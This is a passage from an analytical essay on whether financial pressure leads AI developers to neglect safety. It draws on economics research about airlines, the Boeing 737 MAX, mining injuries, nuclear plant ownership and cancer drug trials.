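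Insurance may not solve the problem. A company with few assets has little reason to buy it, because much of the premium would cover losses the company would never have to pay. If it does buy insurance, the effect on safety depends on what the insurer can check. Shavell contrasts safety devices, which an insurer can inspect cheaply, with the training of a nuclear plant's operators, which it may be unable to judge. An AI developer's insurer could probably confirm that safety tests took place, but would find it harder to judge their quality.

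The judgment-proof problem does not require debt, so it applies better to a company funded by shareholders than risk shifting does. Running down cash makes the problem worse, and so do compute commitments, because suppliers would probably claim part of whatever remained after a disaster. Rich companies can have the problem too. The cost of an accident that did several trillion dollars of damage would exceed what even Anthropic is worth, and its owners would have no financial reason to worry about the excess.

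### When a good name is worth protecting

Companies also keep quality up because customers would leave if it fell. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) shows that this is enough only when a company's price is so far above its costs that cheating customers would lose it more in future profits than it would save. If a good reputation adds $1 billion a year to profits and skimping on quality would save $2 billion once, a company that expects to last for decades will not skimp, but one that expects to fail in eighteen months will, because it has only $1.5 billion to lose. Rose cites this theory, along with related work by the economist Carl Shapiro, among the reasons to expect a link between an airline's finances and its safety.

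Maksimovic and Titman (1991) showed in *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality* that borrowing can make it harder for a company to promise high quality credibly. They also found that debt may help companies whose assets would sell well if they closed. Presumably this is because the owners of a debt-free company could ruin its reputation, close it and keep the proceeds, whereas the owners of an indebted one would have to give the proceeds to creditors. *Product Market Efficiency* presents a later model with a similar result, in which short-term finance discourages cuts in quality because outside investors, not the owners, capture most of the gain.

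Anthropic has profits to protect, since its revenue far exceeds the cost of serving customers. Its claim that the market will reward safe systems is a version of Klein and Leffler's argument. Falling prices would weaken the incentive to keep systems safe, because they shrink the extra profit that a good reputation earns. A more serious problem is that the incentive depends on customers eventually noticing poor quality and caring about it. A business will notice if a coding assistant deletes its files. It is less likely to know how well the developer tested a model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and the victims of such a weapon may never have been customers. Concern for reputation is therefore better at keeping models reliable than at preventing rare catastrophes.

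Rose notes that airlines must meet federal safety rules, so market incentives such as reputation determine how safe they are only where they would choose to do more than the rules require. AI developers' risk management is mostly voluntary, which leaves more room for their finances to affect it.

### When good business makes delay expensive

A company may also neglect safety because business is good. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) combines this possibility with financing constraints in a single model, written with metal mines in mind.

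A mine produces output q and sells it at a world price p. Accidents, A, increase with output and decrease with safety training, T, and safety equipment, E. Training takes workers away from production, so a mine that produces more trains less. Equipment costs R per unit, and R is lower for a company in better financial health, which depends on the price p and on other influences, x, such as its debts. Each accident costs the company κ in higher wages, insurance premiums and bad publicity. The company chooses q and E to make this as large as possible:

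pq − κA(q, T(q), E) − R(p, x)E.

It raises output until the last unit adds as much in accident costs as it brings in. It buys equipment until the last piece saves only as much in accident costs as it costs to finance. If the price then rises, the change in accidents is

dA/dp = (∂A/∂q)(dq/dp) + (∂A/∂T)(dT/dq)(dq/dp) + (∂A/∂E)(dE/dp).

From left to right, the terms are the rise in accidents because the mine works faster, the further rise because it gives up training to do so, and the fall because its better finances let it buy more equipment. Theory alone cannot settle whether the increase or the decrease is larger. An improvement in x, such as a gift of cash, has a simpler effect. It does not make output more valuable, so the mine produces and trains as much as before, buys more equipment and has fewer accidents. This result assumes that output, training and equipment affect accidents independently,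 although Charles and colleagues report that relaxing the assumption changes little. They found both effects in American metal mines, and the incentive to produce had the stronger effect.

If a company can already raise money cheaply, a higher price does not make equipment easier to finance, so the last term is zero and a boom makes the company less safe.

For an AI developer, output corresponds to how fast it releases and sells models, and training corresponds to the tests that delay a launch. Equipment corresponds to anything money can buy without causing delay, such as more safety researchers or better security. On this reading, the model fits AI developers better than the other theories do, because delay can cost them far more than the tests themselves. If a new model would add $5 billion a year to revenue, each extra month of testing costs about $400 million in lost sales. Compute commitments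 can make delay even more expensive. If a developer must pay for its machines even when they are idle, launching late saves it almost nothing on serving customers, so it loses nearly all of the revenue and not just the profit on it.

When metal prices fall, a mine has less cash to spend on safety, but any output it loses by stopping work for safety is also worth less, so the two effects partly cancel out. An AI developer can run short of cash because it has ordered too much computing, even while customers want its next model as much as ever. It then has less money for safety staff but would lose just as much by delaying the model. A shortfall caused by weak demand should be less dangerous, because the developer loses little revenue by holding back a model for another month if customers are indifferent to it.

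Managers may spend less on safety if they need a launch to impress investors. Charles and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Caskey and Ozel, who found that listed companies that only just met earnings expectations had higher injury rates than those that missed or comfortably beat them. Anthropic now has earnings expectations to meet, and OpenAI will too if it lists in 2027.

### Telling a shortage of money from the lure of gain

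The two explanations lead to different expectations about who will cut safety work, when they will do it, and what they will cut.

| | If shortage is the cause | If the lure of gain is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Who cuts most | developers with little cash relative to bills they cannot avoid | developers whose next model would earn most, rich or poor |
| When | slumps in sales or funding | booms, and moments when a rival is about to launch |
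| What they cut | work that costs money, such as safety staff and outside evaluators | work that takes time, such as long tests and gradual releases |
| After new funding, with demand unchanged | safety improves | little changes |
| After a jump in demand | safety improves as cash comes in | safety gets worse |

New funding gives the cleanest test because it adds cash without directly changing what a launch would earn, though the test is imperfect because investors tend to put money in when a company's products are selling well. If a company's valuation fell but its cash did not, its owners would have less to lose, so worse safety afterwards would point to risk shifting or the judgment-proof problem instead of a shortage of cash.

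Simple comparisons between rich and poor companies are a less reliable way to tell whether financial pressure makes companies less safe. Cohn and Wardlaw warn that bad management can cause both accidents and losses, and that accidents cost money. Fast growth can also distort the comparison, because it uses up cash while bringing in many inexperienced staff.

We will not learn much from Anthropic's share sale in November 2026, because the company had plenty of cash beforehand and neither explanation implies that it would test more afterwards. OpenAI's $20 billion funding round would be more informative. If a shortage of money is holding back OpenAI's safety work, closing the round should let it hire more safety staff even if its sales stay flat.

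## Do airlines and aircraft makers become less safe under financial pressure?

Small and medium-sized American airlines have tended to have more accidents after less profitable years, but the evidence for this link is weak at the largest airlines. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are also hard to blame on a shortage of money, because Boeing was making billions of dollars a year when it designed the aircraft. Airlines are unusually easy to study because American carriers must publish their finances and a public agency records their accidents.

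### Accidents after less profitable years

Rose followed 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 to see whether an airline's operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) predicted its accidents the following year. Officially, an accident is an event that kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages the aircraft. On average, an airline had 1.3 accidents a year and a fatal accident about every six years.

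With numbers this low, luck decides most of what happens to an airline in any one year. Rose therefore used a Poisson model, which suits counts of rare events. It gives each flight a small chance of an accident and estimates how that chance varies with the airline's circumstances:

expected accidents = D × exp(a + bM + other factors),

where D is the number of departures in thousands, a is a constant, M is the previous year's margin and b is the effect of the margin on accidents. The other factors include the year, the average length of flights, the airline's experience, and how much it flew abroad or in Alaska. Rose estimated b at −0.969. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher, which is one standard deviation, therefore went with

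0.969 × 0.076 ≈ 7.4%

fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise, since its standard error is compatible with anything from about 15% fewer accidents to very slightly more.

Bad management could cause both losses and accidents, so Rose added carrier fixed effects, which compare each airline only with its own long-run average. If one airline usually earns 6% and has few accidents, while another usually earns 1% and has many, the fixed effects remove that difference. The result then depends only on whether each airline has more accidents after its own worse years. The effect of profits was larger and more precise in this comparison, so lasting differences in management quality can't explain it. A change of management still could, if the new team improved both profits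 and maintenance. Using the previous year's margin also avoids the most obvious kind of reverse causation, in which an accident reduces profits in the year it happens.

Rose also studied incidents, which are hazards that fall short of an accident, such as near collisions in the air. The table shows how incidents varied with each one-point rise in an airline's margin, again comparing each airline only with itself.

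| Size of airline (departures a year) | Accidents, 1957–86 | Reported incidents, 1981–86 |
|---|---|---|
| Small (under 75,000) | 2.8% fewer | 4.2% fewer |
| Medium (75,000 to 225,000) | 1.8% fewer | 2.7% fewer |
| Large (over 225,000) | 0.7% fewer, which could be chance | 0.7% more |

There were too few accidents for Rose to rule out an equal effect at airlines of all sizes. The incident data do rule it out, but they are less reliable because airlines have some discretion over what they report. If struggling airlines hid a larger share of their incidents than other airlines did, the true link would be stronger than the table suggests.

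Rose offers two main explanations for why finances and safety are less closely linked at large airlines. They may find it easier to raise money, or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American safety regulator, may supervise them more closely. OpenAI can also raise far more money than any small airline could, but its risk management is mostly voluntary. If supervision kept the large airlines safe in financially bad years, OpenAI's size will not keep it safe in the same way.

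Rose also did not show that the unprofitable airlines were short of cash. When she added working capital to her model of incidents, small airlines with more of it reported more incidents, the opposite of what we would expect if financing constraints made airlines less safe. She found this hard to interpret. Her airlines' margins were also thin, averaging between about −1% and 2% in the incident data, depending on airline size. OpenAI has plenty of cash, but its losses exceed its revenue, so we can infer little from her percentages about how it would behave.

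### Airlines close to their profit targets

Later work suggests that the least profitable airlines may not be the most dangerous. *Perils and profits* (Madsen, 2013) compared the profits of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 with targets based on each airline's own recent performance. Accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its target, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates*. Each 10% deviation from the target, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. The 915 accidents ranged from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting a parked plane. The pattern also held when Madsen repeated the analysis with 5,829 incidents.

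The airlines furthest below target did not have the most accidents, so a lack of money does not seem to be what made airlines dangerous. Madsen's explanation is that an airline close to its target can reach it by spending a little less on safety. An airline far below can't close the gap that way, and one far above doesn't need to. He doubts that managers make this trade consciously, but argues that people take risks to reach goals without realising it. His finding resembles Caskey and Ozel's on injuries and earnings expectations.

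Madsen's result may also explain why earlier studies disagreed. If accidents rise as an airline approaches its target and fall once the airline has passed it, a straight line fitted to the data will slope up or down depending on whether most of the airlines are below or above their targets. The result doesn't refute Rose, because she measured how profitable an airline was and Madsen measured how far it was from its own target. An airline with a poor margin can be on target if its margin was just as poor the year before.

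Rose's results suggest that safety inspectors should focus on small airlines with falling profits, while Madsen's suggest focusing on any airline about to reach its goal. If Madsen's pattern holds for AI developers, a company narrowly on course to meet its forecast would be more worrying than OpenAI was in November 2026, when it was far behind its own forecast.

### Heavy debts and expensive fuel

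An airline's existing debt also seems to affect its safety. Dionne, Gagné and colleagues (1997) argue in *Debt, moral hazard and airline safety* that more debt can improve how an airline invests but can also weaken managers' incentive to take care. Their results indicate that the benefit to investment was the stronger effect at airlines in good financial condition, while the weaker incentive to take care was the stronger effect at airlines in difficulty. This fits the theory of risk shifting, which applies only to companies with heavy debts. The results are also a reason not to treat borrowing as a danger in itself.

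All these studies compare companies' finances with their accidents, so something else about the companies could explain both. A rise in fuel prices is closer to an experiment, because it raises costs across the industry and no airline's safety record can have caused it. *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance* (Stamolampros, 2022) used monthly American data from June 1990 to December 2014, covering 1,628 accidents and serious incidents. It found 8% to 9% more of them three months after a 10% rise in fuel prices, or roughly one extra every two months. Higher interest rates and a more volatile stock market also preceded months with more accidents and serious incidents.

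Stamolampros then tried to find out whether managers were responsible or whether hard times made staff stressed and careless. He measured managers' choices by the number of workplace safety violations found per inspection, and staff morale by 2,718 online employee reviews. Violations rose after fuel prices did, and they predicted accidents. The reviews did not predict accidents, which he took as evidence that managers were responsible. But he had only 80 months of reviews, against 286 months of violations, so he could easily have missed an effect of morale. The link between fuel prices and violations is also fragile, since it was statistically significant only with the three-month delay.

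Even if the fuel result is right, it may not show the effect of a cash shortage. Stamolampros notes that airlines facing high fuel prices may carry less spare fuel, which leaves pilots with fewer options in an emergency. A rich airline might make the same cut, because spare fuel costs it more too. The study is therefore stronger evidence that airlines cut back on safety when it becomes more expensive than that they do so because they are short of cash.

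### More competition without more accidents

In 1978 the United States stopped controlling airlines' fares and routes but kept its safety rules. Rose found no increase in accident risk after the change, although many people had expected competition to make flying more dangerous by reducing profits and letting in inexperienced airlines. Her model would have shown a jump in any year. A later study by Adrangi and colleagues, which Stamolampros cites, also found no significant effect.

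Raghavan and Rhoades (2005) disagree in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*. With more years of data, they found that accidents per departure had been rising since 1978. Only about one accident in eight in Rose's data was fatal, so a rising rate doesn't necessarily mean that passengers were more likely to die, but it makes the reassuring result less certain. Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker report in *Flying safe* that earlier studies found new airlines had worse safety records than established carriers in the early 1990s.

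The experience after 1978 therefore gives some reason to think that companies can compete hard on price without becoming much less safe if a regulator sets a minimum standard. It provides little evidence about competition without such a standard, which is closer to the position of AI developers.

### How Boeing raced to build the 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus, Boeing's main rival, announced the A320neo, a version of its short-haul jet with engines that burned less fuel. The following summer American Airlines, a longstanding Boeing customer, ordered it in large numbers. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, which would have taken years longer. It decided instead to put new engines on the 737, a design the FAA had first certified in 1967.

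The new engines were larger and changed how the aircraft handled in some situations. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high relative to the oncoming air. Every 737 MAX had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. That went against established engineering principles and an FAA requirement, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020).

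In October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta made the 737 MAX's MCAS software push the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it. All 189 people on board died. Less than five months later, the same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed 157. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) attributes both crashes to faulty technical assumptions, production pressures, a lack of openness by Boeing's management and inadequate oversight by the FAA.

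Commercial decisions affected how Boeing treated MCAS. Boeing was selling the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if regulators required such training. It therefore had a reason to present MCAS as a minor addition. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports the committee's finding that Boeing concealed the system's existence from pilots. Relying on whistleblowers, the investigators also concluded that Boeing had sped up development and that everyone working on the programme could see the schedule pressure.

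The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republican members called it partisan. But its technical account draws on the official accident investigations, which also found failings outside Boeing. The same fault had occurred on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, when a third pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew how to cut power to the system. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know about it. The faulty sensor was second-hand, and the FAA later shut down the repair firm that had rebuilt it. Pressure at Boeing can help explain why a single bad sensor was so dangerous, but not why the aircraft had a bad sensor or why the next crew wasn't told about the earlier fault.

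### Was Boeing short of money?

Boeing made a profit of about $4 billion in 2011, when it launched the MAX, and $10.5 billion in 2018, when the first one crashed. In 2018 it also spent $9 billion buying back its own shares, which a company short of cash does not usually do. The second sensor was already on the aircraft, so using it would have needed little new equipment. But more engineering and testing would have taken time, and drawing attention to MCAS would have threatened Boeing's promise that pilots needed no simulator training.

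Boeing did reuse the 737 partly to save money. In 2011 it was also finishing the 787 Dreamliner, which was more than three years late and far over budget, and this probably made another expensive new aircraft less attractive. But Boeing was profitable, and it made that choice to keep customers and reward shareholders, not because it couldn't pay its bills. More cash would have changed little, since the company was already giving cash to shareholders.

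The Boeing 737 MAX is a much better example of a company tempted by profit than of one short of money. It is only one case, and people studied it because the aircraft crashed. Airbus faced the same competition, and its A320neo had no comparable disaster in its early years, so competition alone cannot explain what went wrong at Boeing.

### What stopped the crashes

Regulation failed at first. The FAA had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing's own employees. It also depended on Boeing for information, some of which Boeing withheld. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that the FAA had suffered "regulatory capture", meaning that it served the company it was supposed to oversee. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules, which would mean that the rules were too weak to prevent the crashes.

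After the Lion Air crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix it. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Authorities around the world grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, in March 2019, with China and the European Union acting before the United States. It was still grounded a year later, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Nearly One Year After Launching Its Boeing 737 MAX Investigation* (2020), and did not carry American passengers again until December 2020.

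The grounding was possible because flight data and wreckage let investigators establish that the two crashes were alike, and because regulators had the legal power to stop every flight. A government can similarly stop an AI developer from offering a model, as the American export restrictions on two Anthropic models showed in June 2026. But nobody can recall a model that users have already downloaded, and misuse of a model may leave less evidence than a plane crash.

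The grounding also cost Boeing billions of dollars (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*). Markets on their own had usually imposed much smaller penalties. Stamolampros cites a 1980s study in which an average crash reduced an airline's stock-market value by about 1%, and another in which manufacturers at fault lost 3.7%. Publicity can also direct attention to the wrong risks. Researchers writing in BusinessDay found that bad press about an aircraft influenced airlines' decisions to buy or sell it, independently of how often such aircraft were lost.

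Law enforcement seems to improve airline safety in ordinary times too. Khadivar and his co-authors compared airlines in 70 countries from 1990 to 2016, accounting for their financial health, and found better safety records where legal rules were stricter and enforcement was stronger. Those countries may differ in other ways that make flying safer, so the comparison does not prove that enforcement was the cause. Still, it is consistent with Rose's suggestion that close supervision can keep an airline's financial trouble from making its flights less safe.

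## What do energy and mining show about cost pressure?

American companies tend to injure more workers when they have less cash to spend, but metal mines also become more dangerous when rising prices bring them more cash. These results come mostly from everyday injuries. Disasters such as refinery explosions and reactor accidents more closely resemble the harms people fear most from AI, but they are too rare to study in the same way.

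### Companies with more debt have more injuries

Most industries don't have public accident records like the airlines do, so Cohn and Wardlaw used a government survey of American workplaces from 2002 to 2009. Their data covered injuries at 25,380 workplaces owned by 2,251 companies, in every industry except finance and regulated utilities. Employers had to log any injury that needed more than first aid. On average, about four in every 100 workers were hurt each year.

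Like Rose with airlines, they compared each workplace with itself over time, and they accounted for that year's conditions in its industry and state. Their main result, the 5.6% rise in injuries, is the effect of an increase in debt equal to about 22% of a company's assets. For an average-sized workplace, with 353 employees, this means less than one extra injury a year. Injuries bad enough to keep someone off work rose by 6.5%. In industries that rely heavily on buildings and machinery, all injuries rose more, by 7.7%.

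A company's debt predicted its injuries over the next two years, but its injuries did not predict its later debt, so the companies were probably not borrowing to pay for accidents. Cash was a worse predictor of injuries than debt. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but this link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace only with itself over time. If a simple shortage of cash were causing the injuries, the link should have been clearer.

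Other studies conflict on whether debt makes companies less safe. Cohn and Wardlaw cite a 2003 study by Filer and Golbe, which found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt, and a working paper by Nie and Zhao, which found more deaths at indebted companies in China's coal industry. They give the first less weight because it used a small sample and did not compare each company with itself over time. Counting violations can also miss harm, because a company can cut safety spending in ways that hurt people without breaking any rules.

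### Three sudden changes in cash

A change of management could still explain both the debt and the injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that changed how much cash some companies had for reasons unrelated to safety.

| Event | Companies affected | Change in injuries for a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday, 2004 | those with profits held abroad | 8.7% fewer with more cash | less certain when the comparison is within industries |
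| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | those with large debts about to fall due | 11.9% more with less cash | injuries at these companies were already on a different trend |
| Oil price swings, 2002–09 | oil producers that also owned other businesses | 8.4% fewer with more cash | only 150 workplaces, owned by 19 companies |

In the tax holiday, the United States let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, and they brought back $312 billion. In the financial crisis, lenders stopped renewing loans, so a company whose loans happened to fall due in 2008 had to find the money elsewhere. The oil test measured whether an oil producer's workplaces other than its wells became safer when the oil price rose and the company had more money to share among them.

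The percentages are rough because Cohn and Wardlaw had to estimate how much cash companies gained or lost in each event. Each test also has a flaw that could produce a misleading result. But the three events affected largely different companies, and it would be a coincidence if three separate flaws all biased the results in the same direction.

The tax holiday is the most useful of the three comparisons for AI developers because it resembles a funding round. It gave companies money without increasing demand for their products, and injuries fell. That supports the idea that OpenAI would do more safety work if it raised more money. But safety takes a larger share of the budget in heavy industry than testing probably does at an AI developer. Cohn and Wardlaw cite Patterson-UTI, a drilling company that estimated it spent $150 million, or 7% of its income, on training and safety improvements between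 2001 and 2010. Cutting a budget of that size can save a company a noticeable amount.

### Why higher metal prices lead to more injuries

Whatever brings in more cash may also make it more expensive to stop work, so more cash does not always make a workplace safer. Charles and colleagues separated the effect of having more cash from the effect of costlier stoppages, using records from 1983 to 2015 for about 2,550 American mines, two-thirds of them gold mines. World markets set metal prices, and no American mine is big enough to influence them, so a mine's safety record cannot explain a price change.

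When the price of a mine's metal rose by 1%, the mine's total working hours rose by 0.33% in the following quarter. Injuries per full-time worker rose by 0.15%, so longer hours alone do not explain the rise in injuries. Government inspectors on routine visits found 0.13% more safety violations overall and 0.05% more violations that they blamed on serious negligence by the employer. At this rate, doubling the gold price would raise a gold mine's injury rate by about 11%.

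Two less worrying explanations do not fully account for these numbers. The first is that mines hire in good times, and new workers have more accidents. Injuries rose about three times as fast among people who had been at the mine for less than six months, but they also rose among longer-serving staff. The second is that workers may report more injuries when they feel secure in their jobs, but the increase also appeared in sudden physical injuries, which are hard to hide.

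To find the effect of cash alone, Charles and colleagues looked at mines whose owners also mined other metals. If a company owns a gold mine and a silver mine, a rise in the price of silver gives it more money to spend on safety at the gold mine, but stopping gold production for training costs no more than before. A 1% rise in the price of the owner's other metals reduced a mine's injury rate by 0.021%. The price of a randomly chosen metal that the company did not mine had no effect, so the result does not simply reflect a general metals boom.

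These figures do not mean that the lure of gain matters seven times as much as a shortage of cash. The owner probably passes on only part of what a sister mine earns, so 0.021% understates the effect of a full share of the money. The 0.15% is what remains after the extra cash has prevented some injuries, so the pull towards production must be stronger than that figure suggests, although these data do not show how much stronger.

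If extra cash offsets some of the harm from a boom, the offset should be largest at the mines that most need cash. The results fit this, though not conclusively. A 1% price rise increased injuries by 0.074% at companies with a single mine, which have no one else to draw on for money, and by 0.164% at mines belonging to larger groups, which have easier access to it. If AI developers behave similarly, a jump in demand would erode caution more at Google or Anthropic than at a developer desperate for cash.

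High metal prices can also lead a company to mine sections with unstable ground, which may be too expensive to make safe when prices are lower. An AI developer faces a similar choice when it could sell a model for a high price but considers it risky.

The two effects help explain why earlier research seemed contradictory. Asfaw and co-authors, whom Charles and colleagues cite, found that American underground coal mines had fewer injuries when they were more profitable, yet studies of whole economies find more injuries in booms. Profits can make a workplace safer if they come without pressure to produce more, but booms usually bring that pressure.

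### A worn valve at a rich company

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. According to Cohn and Wardlaw, the Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve.

BP probably was not short of money. It produced oil as well as refining it, the price of oil had been rising since 2002, and the price of a valve was trivial for a company of its size. Cohn and Wardlaw found that an oil producer's other workplaces, which include refineries, usually became safer when the oil price rose. Texas City was an exception, but their finding is an average, so one accident does not refute it.

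A manager at a rich company can still be short of money, because head office sets the budget. Cohn and Wardlaw note that a workplace may cut safety spending to meet a short-term cost target, and the safety specialists they interviewed repeatedly described budgets as an obstacle. At such a workplace, how much money the company has matters less than how much reaches the people responsible for safety. The results from sister mines suggest that companies do share money between their operations on average, but some plants may still get none.

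A safety team at an AI developer could likewise lack staff or computing, even if the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet, if managers gave those resources to product teams. This complicates the test of whether a shortage of money is harming safety at OpenAI. If OpenAI raised $20 billion and its safety work did not improve, the company might have been tempted by faster sales all along, or the safety team might have needed money and not received it. Figures for the team's budget and share of computing would help distinguish these explanations.

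### Nuclear plants run for profit

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices based on their costs. The new owners had to sell electricity at market prices, and some policymakers feared they would neglect safety to make more money.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes at the reactors that utilities sold with changes at those they kept. She measured safety by unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' radiation exposure. All four fell at the sold reactors relative to the others, though the estimates were imprecise because such events are uncommon. Hausman cites work by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, who found that the same sales raised output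 by 10 percentage points, so the new owners had not made the plants safer by running them less.

The safety improvement may be smaller than Hausman thought. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods used to study emergency shutdowns. The estimated effect of the sales became much smaller, and was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied to their criticisms in *Comment* (2019). The two sides disagree about whether the new owners made the plants safer, but neither reported that the plants became more dangerous under them.

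Why would the pursuit of profit harm safety in a mine but not in a nuclear plant? A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so its owner loses a lot of money whenever it stops. A 1,000-megawatt plant selling power at $40 per megawatt-hour (an invented price) would lose

1,000 × 24 × $40 = $960,000

of revenue for each day offline, and save little on fuel. Maintenance that prevents a malfunction therefore protects both the public and the owner's income. In a mine, by contrast, training interrupts production, and most injuries do not stop it for long. A utility with regulated prices may also have cared less about a shutdown, because it could recover its costs from customers.

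Hausman stresses that this depends on a strict regulator with the power to close unsafe plants. Without one, an owner would lose money only from faults that stopped the reactor by themselves. She also notes that the judgment-proof problem weakens the incentive to prevent a catastrophe, even for the owner of a profitable plant. She warns that her results may not apply to a plant about to close, because its owner has few future profits to protect and might skip repairs.

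An AI developer has some of the same incentives once a model is on sale. Its machines cost almost as much when idle as when busy, so it has good reason to prevent failures that take the service offline. But a model that gives dangerous help to a criminal can keep earning money from everyone else, unless a government makes the developer withdraw it. Before launch, the developer is more like the mine, because testing delays sales.

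### Do unsafe companies go out of business?

Unsafe companies do not seem to fail usually, at least in Oregon, so investors may lack one reason to insist on safety. Pagell and colleagues (2020), in *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival*, followed more than 100,000 organisations there over 25 years and found that those with safe workplaces were less likely to survive and did not last as long. They judged safety by whether workers had made claims for disabling injuries, according to Safety+Health's *Researchers study link between worker safety, business longevity*. An organisation counted as surviving if it kept operating, even under a new owner.

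Older and larger organisations, which already had the best chance of surviving, gained the most from being unsafe. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies neglect safety only when desperate. *Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety, study finds* (2020), a university press release, adds that some businesses are both safe and competitive, but they are not the norm.

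Pagell and colleagues could not explain why companies with claims lasted longer. One of them, Anthony Veltri, told Oregon State University that unsafe organisations gain an economic advantage, which would be true if they saved money on precautions. But strong demand could also be the cause. A busy company is more likely to survive, and evidence from mines suggests it is also more likely to hurt its workers. In that case, a struggling company could not save itself by cutting safety.

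Cohn and Wardlaw found that a one-standard-deviation rise in a company's injury rate preceded a 6.1% fall in its value relative to its assets. They put the cost at roughly $99,000 per injury, including lost working time and the higher wages people demand for dangerous jobs, though they warn against taking the estimate too seriously. Both findings can be true, because a company can lose value without closing. If injuries are that expensive, shareholders would gain from preventing more of them, so companies that don't may be short of cash or badly run.

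In all of this research, the victims are mostly employees, who can demand higher pay, make claims or leave. Outsiders harmed by an AI model have less influence over the developer's costs.

### What injury counts leave out

An employer's injury log gives a death and a cut that needs stitches one entry each. At the average injury rate, a workplace with 353 employees would record

353 × 4.13% ≈ 15

injuries a year. Judged only by the number of entries, the 15 deaths at Texas City look like an ordinary year at an ordinary workplace. Injury counts also omit harm to anyone outside the company. When the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010 while drilling a well for BP, 11 workers died and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for nearly three months. A count of injured workers would include the deaths and ignore the oil.

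Disasters are too rare for researchers to solve this by counting them. Suppose that each reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic accident each year, and that new owners double the risk at 50 reactors. Over ten years, the expected number of accidents at those reactors rises from 0.05 to 0.1. The chance of seeing no accident falls only from 95% to 90%, so we could learn almost nothing from a clean record about whether the risk had doubled. Hausman acknowledges that she could not measure the risk of catastrophe directly. She had to assume that plants with fewer fires and malfunctions were also less likely to have a disaster.

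That assumption is more reasonable for some measures than for others. A malfunction that forces a reactor to shut down could be the first step towards a serious accident. Everyday workplace injuries are less closely connected to disasters, since many are falls and strains. The aluminium company Alcoa introduced a four-mile-an-hour speed limit for forklifts in one plant, which probably prevented collisions but would do nothing about a worn valve. A company under pressure could keep its injury rate low with cheap measures like this while putting off the expensive repairs that prevent explosions.

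## What do pharmaceuticals show about commercial pressure on testing?

Drug companies with plenty of money have sometimes responded worse to discouraging test results than companies with little. Among small developers of cancer drugs, those with the most cash were the most likely to keep developing drugs that then did badly. Merck was making billions of dollars a year when American regulators criticised it for minimising signs that its painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks. The drug industry resembles AI development more closely than aviation or mining does, because a drug company spends for years before it earns anything and uses test results to decide whether to proceed. The main difference is that a drug company cannot sell a drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it.

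### From the first trial to approval

A company tests a new drug on people in three phases. The costs below are averages for large companies' trials between 1983 and 1994, in year-2000 dollars.

| Phase | People in the trial | Main purpose | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | usually fewer than 30 | to check that the drug is safe | $15.2 million |
| II | up to a few hundred | to check safety and see whether it works | $23.5 million |
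| III | up to several thousand | to confirm both on a large scale | $86.3 million |

The company then sends its results to the FDA, which decides whether the company may sell the drug and what warnings the label must carry. The law makes the agency responsible for ensuring that drugs are safe for the uses on the label, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht* (2019). Because each phase costs more than the one before, a company that drops a weak drug after Phase I avoids spending about $110 million on further trials.

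### Small companies that would not give up

Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, studied 235 cancer drugs that entered Phase I between 1990 and 2002. They compared established companies with small ones that had at most $30 million in revenue and usually only one or two drugs in development. They divided the small companies by whether they held at least $30 million in cash.

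| | Established companies | Small, with little cash | Small, with plenty of cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs that entered Phase I | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Moved to Phase II within two years | 63 (45%) | 28 (51%) | 31 (76%) |
| Of those, moved to Phase III within three years | 22 (35%) | 7 (25%) | 1 (3%) |

The cash-rich small companies moved the largest share of their drugs into Phase II and had the worst results there. Tumours shrank in about 4% of their patients, compared with 12% in the established companies' trials.

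Guedj and Scharfstein blame managers' attachment to their only product. In their model, a manager goes ahead with Phase II if

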